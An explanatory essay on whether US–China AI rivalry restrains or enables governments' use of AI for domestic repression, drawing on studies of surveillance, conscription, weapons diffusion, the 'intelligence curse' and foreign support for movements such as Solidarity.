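# Does international AI rivalry restrain or enable domestic AI-enabled repression?

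## What the question means and why the answer is disputed

AI-enabled repression is a government's use of artificial intelligence to monitor, censor, identify, intimidate or punish people for political ends, whatever the type of regime. Most of it today relies on surveillance AI, meaning systems that recognise faces, scan messages or join separate databases to identify or track people. In one well-documented case, the Moscow metro's surveillance system identified Nikolay Glukhin in 2019, an activist who had held a one-man demonstration. He took the case to the European Court of Human Rights and won in 2023, as Anastasopoulos and Lian recount in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026). Russian authorities first used face recognition to find people who had already protested, but after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 they began to intercept people before they could demonstrate, according to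 The Signal (2023).

Democracies buy similar tools. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of AI systems suited to authoritarian practices, includes predictive policing software used by several US police departments among its examples. Such software counts as AI-enabled repression only where officials use it for political ends.

International rivalry means lasting competition between states that treat each other as threats, whether or not they go to war. China and the Soviet Union were rivals in this sense for decades. The People's Liberation Army built Line 1, Beijing's first underground line, and for a time kept it for its own use, as part of a civil-defence effort to deter a Soviet attack, as Bequelin notes in *Shooting the Suns* (2026), an essay on China and AI. An external threat is the risk, real or perceived, that another state will attack, coerce or subvert one's own. Governments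 act on their perception of this risk, as China did, although the full-scale Soviet attack never came.

International AI rivalry is competition between countries over who builds, controls and spreads advanced AI, mainly frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time. The dispute is over whether this competition makes governments more or less likely to use AI to repress their own populations.

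### Why rulers have needed people

Repression used to take an enormous amount of labour. By 1988 East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, together roughly one in sixty of the population, according to the Stasi Records Agency. Even the Soviet KGB did not have enough people to read the millions of reports it received, according to Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026), which cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Secret policing on this scale needs high state capacity, which is a state's ability to tax, administer, gather information and control its own officials.

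Rulers had the most difficulty controlling their own officials. An informer can invent or omit things, a clerk can lose a file, and a conscript can decline to fire. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence over institutions, explains why this restrained rulers. If a government does too much harm to the part of the population from which it recruits its police and army, those forces may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individuals and whole units can also refuse particular orders. The Stasi had tens of thousands of employees, but they did not prevent citizens' committees from occupying its Erfurt office on 4 December 1989, or a crowd from storming its Berlin headquarters six weeks later.

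Rulers also depended on the rest of the population for work, taxes and military service, and most of what a state does relies on people complying voluntarily. *Gradual Disempowerment* contrasts this with rentier states, which live on oil revenue or other outside income. Their governments have less need to tax their citizens, and also less need to listen to them. Oil states differ from others in many ways besides their tax base, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it illustrates the argument's prediction that a government whose revenue comes from machines would also have less need to listen to its citizens.

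### What AI changes

AI has reduced the need for people first in watching citizens and reading their messages. Many African governments have collected phone records, tax rolls and bank data for decades with little legal restraint, and AI lets officials search these previously dormant files in seconds, according to Global Voices. The political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, quoted in Kling's *1984 finally has arrived*, write that "no one has to pay a software program" to read messages or follow people's movements. The software itself costs money, but that cost does not grow with each extra message the way a payroll does. The political scientists add that citizens who assume the state is watching will change their behaviour without being forced.

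That last point makes repression hard to measure. Most cross-country studies of repression track physical integrity rights, meaning freedom from political imprisonment, torture, disappearance and killing by the state. A government that frightens people out of protesting may jail and kill fewer of them, and so score better on these measures even as it tightens control.

The most careful evidence on labour comes from China, where *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched local police purchases of face-recognition systems with records of unrest and police recruitment. A year after a police department bought the technology, local police hiring was significantly lower, and a larger share of new recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols.

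Whether the systems also reduced unrest was harder to establish, because police buy more of them after unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore tested whether weather that makes protest more likely led to less unrest where police already had more AI. One standard deviation more AI reduced the effect of such weather on unrest by about a quarter. AI combined with high-resolution cameras reduced it by about half, while cameras alone and AI bought by other local agencies had no such effect. The estimate of a quarter is rough, with a standard error half its size, and the economists do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI. But the pattern is consistent with software doing some of the work of patrol officers.

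Anastasopoulos and Lian doubt that this can scale to whole populations. Suppose a system is 99 percent accurate and scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats to the regime. It would catch nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The police could either ignore the alerts, making the system useless, or pursue them and make enemies of people who had been loyal or indifferent. Anastasopoulos and Lian regard this limit as permanent, but the arithmetic alone doesn't establish that. A second, independent test with the same accuracy would reduce the 10,000 to about 100, and cheap AI is good at rechecking a person's files. Their other objections are harder to overcome. People change their habits once they know what the system looks for, and local officials feed it numbers that please their superiors.

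Iran's government has used AI to replace some of the people who do its surveillance, but it still needs men who are willing to shoot protesters. It installed AI-driven street cameras to enforce the dress code after the protests that began in 2022, and women went on defying it. In January 2026 millions of people took to the streets in all 31 provinces. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and Anastasopoulos and Lian say the death toll may have exceeded thirty thousand. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the challenges that very rapid AI progress would bring, argues that a dictator with a completely loyal automated army and police force could suppress an uprising without anyone's consent. The same machines could also make coups easier.

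### The two answers

On the restraining view, a ruler who faces a strong rival needs the public's talent and cooperation. Competition rewards the state with the more productive economy, the more inventive engineers and the more willing soldiers, and repression damages all three. Mass mobilisation is the extreme case, because a government that draws a large share of the population into an army or war economy has to offer the public something in return. A rival can also fund and shelter dissidents, broadcast what the censors cut, take in people who leave, and embarrass the ruler in front of third countries. A persecuted opposition would get much less help in a world with one dominant power, or one where no power cared about it.

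The enabling view starts from the same threat. Rulers can call their critics foreign agents, and frightened citizens may believe them. Rulers can also cite the threat to justify emergency centralisation, the transfer of power to the executive with fewer checks. The threat also leads governments to spend more on AI, and the systems they build against a foreign enemy work on opponents at home. In smaller states, rivalry enables repression through patrons, outside powers that fund, arm or protect a client government or movement. A patron anxious to keep a friendly ruler from siding with its rival will supply surveillance tools and overlook their use.

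Much of the disagreement is about whether national strength will still depend on people in an age of AI. If it does, rivalry makes rulers depend more on their populations. But if strength comes increasingly from data centres and autonomous weapons, rivalry drives investment in machines that make those populations dispensable. *Gradual Disempowerment* accepts the historical part of the argument that rivalry restrains repression, attributing much of the growth of political rights to the state's need for workers and soldiers. However, it also gives geopolitical competition as a leading reason why governments will use automation to eliminate that need.

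### A ledger of costs

A simple ledger helps to keep the arguments apart. It is an illustration, not a finding, and its numbers are arbitrary. Let B be the benefit of repression to the ruler. Against it stand four costs: enforcement (E), the taxes, work and military service lost from an alienated public (L), penalties from abroad (P) and backlash at home (D). Repression pays when

B > E + L + P + D.

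In the base case, B is 10, the enforcement cost E is 4, L is 5, P is 1 and D is 2. E, L, P and D add up to 12, which is more than B, so the ruler holds back. If AI makes surveillance cheaper and E falls from 4 to 1, the total drops to 9 and the ruler represses, even though no other term has changed. The same happens for any E below 2.

| Term | Base case | With AI | Effect of rivalry on the restraining view | Effect of rivalry on the enabling view |
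|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, benefit to the ruler | 10 | 10 | Little change | Rises, because opponents look like a rival's agents |
| E, enforcement | 4 | 1 | Little change | Falls, as military AI spreads to the police and patrons supply tools |
| L, lost taxes, work and service | 5 | 5 | Rises, because the state needs its people to compete | Falls in time, as machines replace workers and soldiers |
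| P, penalties from abroad | 1 | 1 | Rises, as rivals expose and punish abuses | Falls, as patrons shield their clients |
| D, backlash at home | 2 | 2 | Rises, as outsiders support the opposition | Falls, as dissent comes to look like disloyalty |

Small changes in these terms can reverse the result. If AI keeps enforcement costs low but rivalry raises L from 5 to 7, the total costs are 11 and the ruler holds back again. If there is no AI, E returns to 4, but a foreign threat could raise B to 12 and eliminate the backlash. The total costs would then be 10, which is less than B, so the ruler would gain from repression without any new technology.

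The terms also affect one another, which the sum doesn't show. For example, a fall in E can raise D through the false alarms that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe. If AI cuts enforcement to 1 but wrongful arrests push the backlash from 2 to 4, the costs are 11 and the ruler gains nothing from the purchase. Real rulers also choose how much to repress and whom, and they can misjudge any figure in the table.

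### The rivalry in late 2026

AI is bipolar, meaning that two powers are far ahead of the rest, rather than multipolar, with three or more of comparable strength. As of May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the computing power used to train and run AI, and China had 15 percent (Segal, *The AI Balance of Power*, Council on Foreign Relations). The gap between their models is narrower. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the lag may reach nine months as US restrictions take effect. The two governments cooperate a little and compete a great deal. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set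 up AI safety channel*, 2026). In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, in the same week that the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea each hope to lead in some part of the supply chain, though Segal doubts that they can catch up if frontier models continue to need huge amounts of energy, computing power and capital. Many other countries matter mainly as partners for the leading powers to win over. In July China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South (Asia Times, 2026).

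How far China lags behind the AI frontier makes little difference to someone facing a police camera. Face recognition was good enough to pick out a lone demonstrator in the Moscow metro in 2019, and a government can buy it even if it is far behind in AI. Frontier AI matters more for work that still requires people, such as weighing thousands of alerts, running a ministry or, eventually, commanding troops.

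## Whether competition makes rulers depend on their people

The view that rivalry restrains repression rests on a bargain in which the public supplies soldiers and money for war and gains rights in return. Otto Hintze, a German historian, argued in the early twentieth century that military competition had shaped the constitutions of European states. Charles Tilly, an American sociologist, later gave the best-known account of how rulers built the modern state while preparing for war.

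Hariri and Wingender's *The Perils of Modern Arms* sets out the usual account of how war made rulers depend on their people, then adds to it. Muskets took little training and worked best when many men fired at once, so success in war required large armies. These were expensive, and rulers needed officials to collect taxes, find recruits and move supplies. To get the money and the men, rulers had to give lenders legal protection for their loans and give taxpayers and conscripts representation. The wider public gained the vote in the nineteenth century, when rulers also feared revolution.

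Governments have rewarded military service with money as well as rights. *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) notes that the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage attribute the steep taxes on the rich in the twentieth century to the two world wars, because governments wanted to compensate the men who had fought. The United States gave pensions to Civil War veterans and, after 1945, benefits to veterans under the G.I. Bill. These measures do not protect anyone from the police or from government surveillance.

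*War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* argues that leaders try to maximise their resources regardless of how much competition they face from abroad. If so, a foreign rival gives the public less new bargaining power than Tilly's account implies, because the ruler was already taking as much as possible.

### Conscription and the vote

Conscripts might win the vote as a reward for their service, or because the government fears what a large body of armed men could do. Ingesson and colleagues distinguish these explanations by the timing and scope of reform. A reward should come during a war, when service is most dangerous, and go to the people who serve. Fear should peak just after a war, when the soldiers are home but still mobilised, and should lead to wider changes, such as making governments answer to parliaments.

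They combined records of conscription, war and voting rights from 1817 onwards, leaving out years when all men in a country could already vote. That left 1,371 country-years (one country observed for one year) and 47 cases where a government extended the vote to poorer men, from Portugal in 1834 to Brazil in 1985. They then estimated the chance of an extension in a given year, adjusting for income, growth, urbanisation, rural inequality and dependence on oil and mineral revenue.

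| | At peace | At war |
|---|---|---|
| No conscription | about 1.5% | about 1.5% |
| Conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |

Only the 11.9 percent figure differs significantly from the rest. Conscription had no such effect on votes for women, whom almost no state conscripted, so a general wave of reform is less likely to explain the result. Conscription also did not make dictatorships more likely to become democracies, even immediately after a war. The evidence therefore fits better with rulers granting the vote in return for military service than with rulers granting it out of fear.

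Canada in 1917 is one of the clearest historical examples of competition making a government depend on its people. The government needed conscripts for the First World War and conscription was unpopular, so it gave the vote to everyone serving in the armed forces, including nurses, Indigenous soldiers and people under 21. Britain introduced conscription in 1916 and dropped the property requirement for male voters in 1918.

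Germany fits this argument less well. Bismarck gave all men over 25 the vote in 1871, after a war that conscripts had fought, but in 1878 he pushed through a ban on socialist organisations and newspapers, and voters could go to prison for what they printed.

The data include only 47 extensions, so the wartime figure must rest on a small number of cases. Even if it is right, it gives little support to the view that AI rivalry restrains repression, because the United States and China are competing without fighting, and the peacetime figures of 1.5 and 2.3 percent are statistically indistinguishable. It took mass mobilisation for an actual war, rather than just having a rival, to earn people the vote.

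### Railways and missiles

Mass mobilisation depended on technology. Before railways, armies mostly ate what they could find along the way, and an army of millions would have starved. Railways could carry far more food, ammunition and men, and the telegraph let generals command these larger armies. France first made major use of railways in war during its Italian campaign of 1859. States could now put a tenth of their people in uniform, which made it hard to keep exempting the middle classes from service. Prussia had adopted universal conscription in 1813, but Austria followed only in 1868, Russia in 1874 and Britain in 1916.

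*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) tracks the size of armies in thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, using 443 country-years of war. The average wartime army had 95,000 men in the seventeenth century, 480,000 in the nineteenth and 2.8 million in the twentieth. Comparing each country with itself over time, the paper finds that armies were about two million men larger after 1859. The share of the population under arms rose by 2.1 percentage points, from an eighteenth-century average of 1.6 percent. It fell by 2 points after 1970, roughly when modern cruise missiles became usable, almost reversing the rise. The French Revolution, which many scholars credit with inventing the nation in arms, had no detectable effect across the thirteen powers.

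Dates are a crude test because much else changed after 1859, so Onorato and colleagues also measured railway track. Each extra thousand kilometres was associated with about 44,000 more wartime troops, while owning cruise missiles was associated with a mobilised share at least 1.3 percentage points lower. States that wanted big armies might simply have built more railways, but research on the period suggests that governments expecting war mostly nationalised their railways and rarely laid more track. There is no similar evidence to ease this concern about missiles. Great powers have also fought few wars since 1970, and nuclear weapons arrived in the same decades, so the decline of the mass army is less well explained than its rise.

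Rulers depended on a large share of their people as soldiers for only about a century. Before then they often hired foreigners, who made up about half of the Dutch Republic's army in the seventeenth century and more than four-fifths of the men under Swedish command in several battles late in the Thirty Years War. These foreigners had no claim to a vote in the country that hired them, but taxpayers there could bargain over the money to pay them. Autonomous weapons have no claim to a vote either. Whether taxpayers can bargain over them in the same way depends on where the money for the weapons comes from.

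The end of the mass army is also the best evidence against panic. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from the men it no longer needed as soldiers. Ingesson and colleagues found that democracies without conscription were no more likely to collapse than democracies with it. Rights can evidently outlast the bargain that produced them, at least for some decades and while the government still needs workers and taxpayers.

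### Dictators with better weapons than their countries could make

Countries that were not yet democracies when modern weapons arrived have been less likely to become democracies since. *Jumping the Gun* (Hariri and Wingender, 2023) traces when each independent country adopted 29 military technologies between 1820 and 2010, including the breech-loading rifle, the machine gun and the combat helicopter. The weapons spread much faster than prosperity. According to Scientia's *Democratisation Becomes Less Likely When Arms Technology Surpasses Economic Development* (2024), the poorest countries in 2010 had lower incomes per person than the richest had in 1820, but they had as many of these technologies as the rich countries had in the 1960s.

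At a given income, autocracies whose arsenals were more advanced than the median were half as likely to democratise as the others. One reason is that a small loyal force with modern weapons can defeat a large crowd. Resistance to a regime raised the chance of democratisation significantly, but only where weapons were not ahead of the economy. The other reason is that modern weapons do more damage per soldier and per dollar, so a ruler needs fewer conscripts and less tax, and has less reason to bargain with the public for them. In the previous section's ledger, such an arsenal reduces both enforcement (E) and the loss from an alienated public (L).

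Hariri and Wingender used geography to address the possibility that secure dictators simply buy more weapons. They predicted each country's arsenal from what other countries had adopted, giving more weight to closer ones because weapons tend to spread between nearby countries. A dictator has little say over what other governments buy, so if autocracies in well-armed regions democratise less often, the dictator's own strength is unlikely to be the whole explanation. By this method, they estimated that the most advanced arsenals reduced the chance of democratisation by about 1.3 percentage points a year compared with the least advanced, or 14 points over ten years.

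The method assumes that neighbours' weapons affect a country's politics only through that country's own arsenal. This is a big assumption for a study of rivalry, because well-armed neighbours are also frightening, and that fear could affect politics too. Hariri and Wingender reported that their predictor was not related to wars, military disputes, trade or income.

Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023) reran the analysis in *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*. The main results held up when they gave older weapons less weight and when they left out any one country, decade or region. The check on the neighbours held up less well. Sen and colleagues shuffled the predictor at random a thousand times. Only 21 shuffled versions were as strongly linked to war as the real one, and none was as strongly linked to military disputes. They had to use a shortcut because the full test would have taken about ten days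 to run, but the result suggests that the predictor does pick up some foreign threat.

That makes the estimate less clear, but it doesn't support the view that rivalry restrains repression. If part of the 1.3 points comes from living among armed neighbours and not from the dictator's own weapons, then foreign threats were themselves holding democracy back.

AI fits this history differently in countries that build it and countries that import it. In Western Europe the same industrialists supplied the army and the civilian economy. Krupp and Vickers, for instance, made steel before they made guns. Citizens grew richer and harder to ignore as their rulers grew better armed. Something similar could happen in the few countries that build frontier AI. But a government that imports its surveillance systems gets the means of control without an industry whose skilled workers might have stood up to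 it.

### Whose work AI competition requires

AI rivalry can restrain rulers only if the effort involves a large part of the public, as the world wars did. To some extent it does, since a country gets most of the economic benefit of AI when millions of workers use it well. Users also provide revenue, taxpayers provide subsidies, and people who live near a proposed data centre can object to it, though governments that cite foreign competition have ways to overcome their objections.

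Open societies may also be better at competing. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel 2026), a review of why democracies arose and whether they will last, cites research in which countries that democratised later gained about 20 percent in income per person. A study of 132 countries over 37 years found autocracies less innovative, but other studies found no link. But von Knebel expects AI to remedy a traditional weakness of dictatorships. Soviet planners could not process enough information to run an economy from the centre, and machines that can would remove a reason to let other people make decisions.

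There is a stronger case that competition makes rulers depend on a few people. An army that needed a tenth of the population had to bargain with nearly every family. A frontier AI company needs a few thousand employees, advanced chips and a great deal of electricity. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect control to rest with the companies that build AI, the states that host them, and the suppliers of chips, robots, raw materials and power. Governments compete hard for skilled people, and von Knebel points to Chinese firms recruiting engineers from Taiwan and South Korea. But governments can do this without educating the whole population, let alone pleasing it.

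Scarce workers also bargain for themselves. Drago and Laine describe how technology companies attract programmers with high salaries, shares, free meals and laundry. These programmers have real bargaining power, but it doesn't give anyone outside the company a vote. A ruler could treat a few thousand engineers extremely well while surveilling everyone else.

In countries that neither build AI nor supply its parts, people may lose some of their leverage over their rulers. Boix, a political scientist at Princeton, warns that automation could bring factories back to rich countries and cause poorer ones to lose their industries early. That would weaken the development and equality that help democracies survive.

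### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine extend the point from AI companies to the whole economy. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people produce taxes and profits and can threaten those organisations' hold on power. Governments build schools, courts and roads because educated and secure citizens produce more, and those citizens then have the money and confidence to make demands. If AI could do nearly all of their work more cheaply, revenue would come from the AI companies and their customers, schools would no longer pay for themselves, and people without wages would have little to bargain with. Drago and Laine call this loss of any incentive to invest in people the intelligence curse.

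They take the name from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and be governed worse than others. An obvious problem with the parallel is that resource-rich countries have fared very differently from one another. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each country throughout. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor.

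Drago and Laine draw the comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Rulers in Oman and most of the other Gulf monarchies faced that threat and provided public services to placate their people. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat would have the same effect in an automated state, since the ruler could identify plotters early and use drones against an uprising. Even if the ruler did provide services, he could take them away later.

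A ruler's generosity is weak evidence of how repressive he is. The Sultan of Oman gave his subjects hospitals but remained an autocrat. Von Knebel suggests that wealthy Gulf-style autocracies might be the most stable in an automated world, because they could afford to be popular. People in such a state might live comfortably but still have no protection against arrest.

Norway is the other exception. It had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine cite research showing that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is more encouraging than their overall argument, because it suggests that revenue from AI would do most of its political damage where rulers are already unaccountable.

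Drago and Laine argue that automation could make competition between states favour repression instead of openness. They borrow a model from *Anarchy as Architect*, an article by Morgan MacInnes and others in International Studies Quarterly (2024), in which states can't freely choose their internal arrangements because rivals will overtake the ones that choose badly. Suppose an open society has a competitive strength of 10 and a repressive one has 7. Rivalry then favours openness, whatever rulers would prefer. If automation raises the open society to 11 and the repressive one to 13, rivalry favours repression, even though both are stronger than before.

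Bronze and iron illustrate the pattern. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite ruled. Iron was common enough to arm much of the population, so power spread more widely. Frontier AI looks more like bronze because it requires huge amounts of capital. Cheap drones might be more like iron, and von Knebel notes a prediction that fully autonomous weapons will reach non-state groups within two decades. A government that had to fear thousands of armed factions might make concessions to them, but few people would want to gain freedom that way.

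Von Knebel's review adds a reason why elites might turn against democracy. They accepted it partly because the gap between rich and poor was narrowing, so redistribution alarmed them less, and partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. If automation widens the gap and replaces those workers and soldiers, elites will have more to lose from elections and less to gain. Democracy has been rare for most of history, so there is no long record of it surviving without these conditions.

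### How much automation it would take

All of this assumes that machines can replace most people, but armies, tax offices and police forces still depend on human staff. The Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025) discusses one obstacle, tacit knowledge, which people use at work but never write down. Drago and Laine expect manual work to last longer than office work because robots lag behind software. Von Knebel thinks that drones are unlikely to replace soldiers entirely in the near term and that governments may still need taxpayers to pay for wars, but considers large-scale automation particularly likely within the next five to ten years.

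The reply that automation is incomplete is correct, but even incomplete automation could make rulers depend less on their people. Armies still needed soldiers after 1970, but they no longer needed a large share of the population, and that was enough to end the bargain over conscription. The ledger below shows how small a drop in dependence might be enough to make repression worthwhile for a ruler. In every row, surveillance AI already makes enforcement easy, and the benefit of repression stays at 10.

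| | E, enforcement | L, lost taxes, work and service | P, penalties from abroad | D, backlash at home | Total cost | Does repression pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance AI, no rivalry | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 9 | Yes |
| Rivalry makes people more valuable | 1 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 11 | No |
| Automation replaces much of their work | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 | Yes |

E, P and D add up to 4, so repression is worthwhile for the ruler whenever L is below 6. Automation would therefore change the ruler's decision if it reduced L from 7 to just under 6, a fall of slightly more than one-seventh. If L fell to 3, penalties from abroad and backlash at home would have to rise by a combined 3, doubling their total, before repression stopped being worthwhile. The numbers are arbitrary, but a restraint that works by a narrow margin can fail long before automation eliminates every job.

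Partial automation could also make rulers more dependent on some workers for a time. When machines do nine-tenths of a job, the people who do the last tenth can stop all of it by walking out. A ruler would have to treat power-station engineers and chip technicians with care. But these groups are small, and a government can buy them off separately more cheaply than it can satisfy a whole population.

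Tax receipts are one way to see whether the change is happening. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich states. Oil brings in about 30 percent of Norway's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine suggest that the intelligence curse will be taking hold when other countries start to get similar shares of their revenue from AI companies. This measure is imperfect because a government can receive most of its money from companies that still employ millions of people. The share of company tax revenue that comes from firms with very few workers would be a better measure.

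Rivalry also affects timing. *Technological Change and the International System*, a study of how countries have adopted technology over the past two hundred years, finds that they adopt it faster when power is less concentrated among states, because governments fear falling behind and becoming vulnerable. So the competition that at first makes workers and soldiers more valuable also shortens the time before machines replace them. The public has to use its leverage before then, by securing courts and elections that can survive once that leverage is gone. Norway had several decades to do this before it found oil, and rivalry with other states was not shortening that time.

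## Foreign support for opposition movements

People who lose their leverage as workers and soldiers may still find an ally abroad. Foreign support helps an opposition movement only if five conditions hold. An outside power must have a motive to act against the government, find a movement worth backing, and reach it with money, information, equipment or a safe place to work. The movement must then use the help and survive the government's reaction.

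Any of these steps can fail. The government may be too useful an ally or too important a trading partner to offend. There may be no organised opposition, or outsiders may choose exiles whom nobody at home follows. Police can seize the money and jam the broadcasts. Activists can quarrel over the money or spend their days writing reports for donors. Taking foreign help also makes the charge of treason easier to believe, and many governments now write that charge into laws against foreign agents.

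Because each step depends on the one before it, a government can defeat the effort by blocking any one of them. If each of the five steps has an 80 percent chance of success, all five succeed about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If better policing cuts the chance of surviving the reaction to 20 percent and the other steps stay the same, the overall chance falls to about one in twelve (0.8⁴ × 0.2 ≈ 0.08). These numbers are arbitrary, and in practice the steps affect one another. For example, frightened activists are harder for outsiders to find.

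### Hungary and Helsinki

In 1956 the United States had a motive to support the Hungarian uprising and a way to reach Hungarians, but it was unwilling to accept the risks of helping them. The Eisenhower administration had talked of liberating Eastern Europe, and Radio Free Europe, a Munich station secretly financed by the CIA, broadcast to Hungary throughout the uprising. On 4 November, as Soviet tanks attacked Budapest, one programme quoted a London newspaper's prediction that if the Hungarians held out for three or four days, the pressure on Washington to send military help would become irresistible. The United States sent no military help. About 2,500 Hungarians died and some 200,000 fled the country.

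Hungarians had reasons of their own to fight, and nobody knows how many fought on because of the radio. But listeners could not tell how far the Americans would go, and some risked their lives on a guess. Washington learned from this. In History News Network's *Why Did Solidarity Succeed in Poland?*, the historian Gregory Domber quotes Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, on the danger of leading people "to do things that go beyond what you are willing to support".

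The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 gave dissidents written promises they could hold their governments to. The Soviet Union wanted the West to accept Europe's post-war borders, and in return it joined 34 other states in promising to respect human rights and allow more contact between people across the Iron Curtain. Soviet newspapers printed the text. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded a group in Moscow to record how their government was breaking its promises, and similar groups followed in other Soviet republics. In Czechoslovakia the signatories of Charter 77 also cited the agreement. The US Congress set up a commission to collect such reports, and Western diplomats could raise prisoners' cases by name at regular review conferences.

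*The Helsinki Effect* (2001), by the political scientist Daniel Thomas, argues that the 1975 Helsinki Accords did a great deal to undermine communist rule. Dissidents could now hold their rulers to a standard those rulers had signed, and the rulers could no longer tell foreign governments that the matter was none of their business. But police could still arrest the dissidents, and for the first decade the agreement made repression more embarrassing without making it less effective. Yuri Orlov, who founded the Moscow Helsinki Group, was sentenced to seven years in a labour camp and five in internal exile. By September 1982 the group had so few members at liberty that they dissolved it. Thomas's account fits the late 1980s better, when Mikhail Gorbachev wanted Western trust and risked losing it by jailing people like Orlov.

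### Poland's Solidarity

Solidarity, a Polish trade union founded in 1980, is the best case for foreign help. It had about ten million members at its height, according to publisher W. W. Norton's description of Seth Jones's history *A Covert Action*. In December 1981 General Wojciech Jaruzelski declared martial law, jailed thousands of activists, suspended every trade union and censored all letters and telephone calls. US President Ronald Reagan saw a chance to weaken the Soviet bloc, and the movement he wanted to back already existed and had its own leader.

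Jones gives the sums in an interview with Weiner, in *Helping the Poles Throw off Moscow's Yoke*. The National Endowment for Democracy, listed in the table, is a foundation that gives US government money to political groups abroad. The Reagan administration and the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, persuaded Congress to create it, partly to fund Solidarity openly. LAWCHA's *solidarity to shock therapy* (2022) recounts this and gives Domber's estimate of the CIA's spending, which is half of Jones's.

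| Source of the money | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | About $20 million (Jones) or $10 million (Domber) | From 1983 |
| National Endowment for Democracy | $9 million to $10 million | 1984 to 1989 |
| AFL-CIO | More than $4 million, most of it already in the endowment's total | 1980s |

Even by Jones's figure, the CIA spent only about two dollars per Solidarity member, based on the union's peak membership. The timing of the CIA's money mattered more than the amount. It sent roughly $2 million in 1983, when Solidarity was underground and had few other backers, whereas more than a third of the endowment's money arrived in 1989, after the worst of the repression was over.

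The money bought typewriters, photocopiers, ink and radio equipment, which couriers smuggled into Poland through half a dozen West European countries. Some of the ink travelled in empty Hershey's syrup containers, according to Origins' *Poland Takes Charge of Its Own Revolution*, a review of Domber's book. Activists used the equipment to print newspapers and once or twice to flash "Solidarity Lives" across the evening news. The CIA worked through so many intermediaries that the Poles did not know where the money came from, according to Kirkus Reviews. That made the charge of treason harder to prove. The agency sent no weapons, because American officials expected the Soviet Union to respond with force and because, according to one of Reagan's advisers, Solidarity didn't want any.

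Martial law banned every public gathering except religious services, so the Catholic Church could offer Poles one of their few legal places to meet, which foreigners could not do. Churches also handed out food and medicine from Western charities. Domber thinks local churches protected the opposition more than American diplomats did.

In 1984, secret bargaining led Poland to release eleven leading opposition figures, and the United States restored scientific exchanges and the Polish airline's flights to Chicago. The broader sanctions were less useful. They didn't end martial law, and Jaruzelski turned to Western Europe for money instead.

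Polish police carried out thousands of raids and planted informers in the underground. They still failed to intercept most of the money and nearly three-quarters of the equipment, according to a later Polish parliamentary inquiry that Jones cites. These figures are a useful baseline for judging what AI might change, because they show how much help could get through when one of the Soviet bloc's better security services had to search by hand.

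Jones believes the CIA's help probably kept Jaruzelski and the KGB from crushing the opposition, though he says nobody can know how much it contributed. Domber gives most of the credit to events in Poland. The opposition had been growing since the mid-1970s, before American money arrived. A collapsing economy and two waves of strikes in 1988, which no American had organised, forced the government to negotiate. But he also thinks Western money let a group of printers, editors and intellectuals work full time, and that these were the moderates the government could strike a deal with.

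The two accounts are compatible. The strikes explain why the government negotiated in 1988, and foreign money helps explain why Solidarity still existed to negotiate with. Neither explains why the Soviet Union allowed the negotiations. According to Origins, Jaruzelski could pursue liberal reforms only after Gorbachev came to power in 1985. Rivalry had given Reagan his reason to help Solidarity, but the negotiations came when the rivalry was easing and the Soviet Union no longer treated every concession to the Polish opposition as a gain for the United States.

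### What happened to other movements

One success is weak evidence of how often foreign help works. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent campaigns 26 percent. Open military or economic aid from a foreign state had no detectable effect on the nonviolent campaigns. It nearly tripled the violent campaigns' chance of success relative to failure, although that estimate was only weakly statistically significant.

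The likely reason is that peaceful movements depend more than armed rebels do on mass participation and on soldiers' reluctance to shoot protesters. Nonviolent campaigns that caused large defections from the security forces were about 46 times more likely to succeed than those that did not. A soldier who thinks the crowd works for a foreign power has less reason to defect, and citizens who think foreigners are handling the matter have less reason to join.

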